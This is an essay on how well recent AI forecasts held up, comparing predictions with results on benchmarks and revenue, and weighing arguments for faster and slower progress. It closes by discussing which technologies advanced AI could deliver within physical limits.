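Recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and the error was slight. Readers who took their "within six months" to mean "within six to 18 months" would have done well.

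| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
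| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but had not expected a score of 97 per cent until 2030. He had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

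Concorde and the jet pack worked but found few buyers. The revenue figures show that AI has not lacked customers, though other things may hold it back. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Other assessments of AI forecasts are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast in one survey was a score of 40 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The same group's forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. "Almost everyone" is therefore too strong, at least for 2025.

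Those who expected the fastest progress did expect too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. At the lower rate, AI would make the final jump to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power.

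Bold claims fare worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Five forecasts chosen for how much attention they drew can't establish how often AI forecasts come true, but they do suggest that AI has beaten expectations more easily on tests than in replacing workers.

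### How caution became a mistake

By early 2025 AI had been improving faster than before for about a year, and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, as someone guided by the history of flattening curves would, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20, so scores on a test can be near zero shortly before they rise sharply.

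Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar experience. Predictions made in mid-January about the length of software tasks AI could complete looked clearly too conservative by early March.

Some sceptics went further and treated doubt as a sufficient argument. Dan Luu, who had graded futurists' predictions strictly and found their record poor, later checked those of Ed Zitron, the best-known critic of the AI industry. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* finds Zitron's reasoning as poor as his results. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose by 22 per cent in 2025 and by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. Zitron's evidence of Meta's decline was an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's user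 numbers, which Luu considers almost useless.

Eighteen months of underestimates do not show that people will keep underestimating AI. Spaceflight also advanced faster than forecast for a few years after Sputnik, and G. Harry Stine concluded that it always would. The forecasts in Todd's table are also not independent, because a single surprise, the faster trend continuing, could make most of them wrong at once.

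### The case for slower progress

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still expects the full automation of work to take more than a decade, for reasons he gives in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Computers mastered chess and algebra long before they could tidy a room or keep a months-long project on course, so their success at tasks that people find hard is a poor guide to how they will do at the rest. Each new group of abilities has also needed a large increase in computing power. Companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on computing power for much longer, because it would become a large share of the economy. He doesn't expect AI researchers to get around this limit with new ideas, because testing those ideas also takes computing power.

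The recent results in mathematics weaken this case less than they seem to. A computer can check a proof or a program automatically, so a model can practise millions of times with immediate marking, which isn't possible for a business plan or a nursing shift. Todd himself finds no large effect on employment or economic output so far, as he and most forecasters had expected. However, the length of the tasks that models can complete has been growing quickly, and staying on course over long tasks is one of the abilities Erdil expects to come late. His objection is about cost and timing, and it would fail if models learned to do a typical office job without another large increase in computing power.

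### Could advanced AI deliver the other missing technologies?

Some AI company leaders expect AI to fulfill old promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2024 that a space colony and the discovery of all of physics would eventually become commonplace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He also listed things that intelligence cannot change, including the speed of light and the time experiments take.

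Advanced AI could help most with technologies that physics allows but that remain impractical. In 2022 researchers from Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained a program to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak, and it held the plasma in shapes that are hard to maintain. Better autopilots could spare flying-car owners most of their pilot training. A richer world could also afford more energy. If the world used ten times as much energy as today, the energy needed for a 1,000-tonne ship to travel at a tenth of light speed would equal about four weeks of world supply instead of nine months.

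Even here, physics sets a minimum power for hovering at a given weight and rotor size. Real rotors need about a third more than that minimum, so a perfect design for a flying car could save just a quarter of the power, unless it made the vehicle lighter or the rotors larger. Some delays would also remain, because engineers would still have to expose reactor steel to neutrons for years, and doctors would still have to wait for children born in low gravity to grow up.

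AI might settle whether warp drives and wormholes, which need undiscovered physics, are possible. It could search for new solutions to Einstein's equations, or prove or refute Hawking's conjecture that the laws of physics rule out time machines. The answer could easily be no, and if usable amounts of negative energy do not exist, AI will not be able to create them.

No intelligence could build a device that contradicts known physics. A cleverer inventor can try more arrangements of parts, but the conservation laws hold for all of them. Any method of sending signals faster than light leads to the paradox of messages into the past, so a better transmitter would not help.

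An AI might discover that one of these laws is only approximate, as Newton's were, but the replacement would still have to reproduce the results that experiments have already confirmed. The AI could find a usable exception only if one exists. The speed of light also limits the AI's own hardware. If half its computers were on Earth and half on Mars, a message and its reply would take between 6 and 45 minutes.
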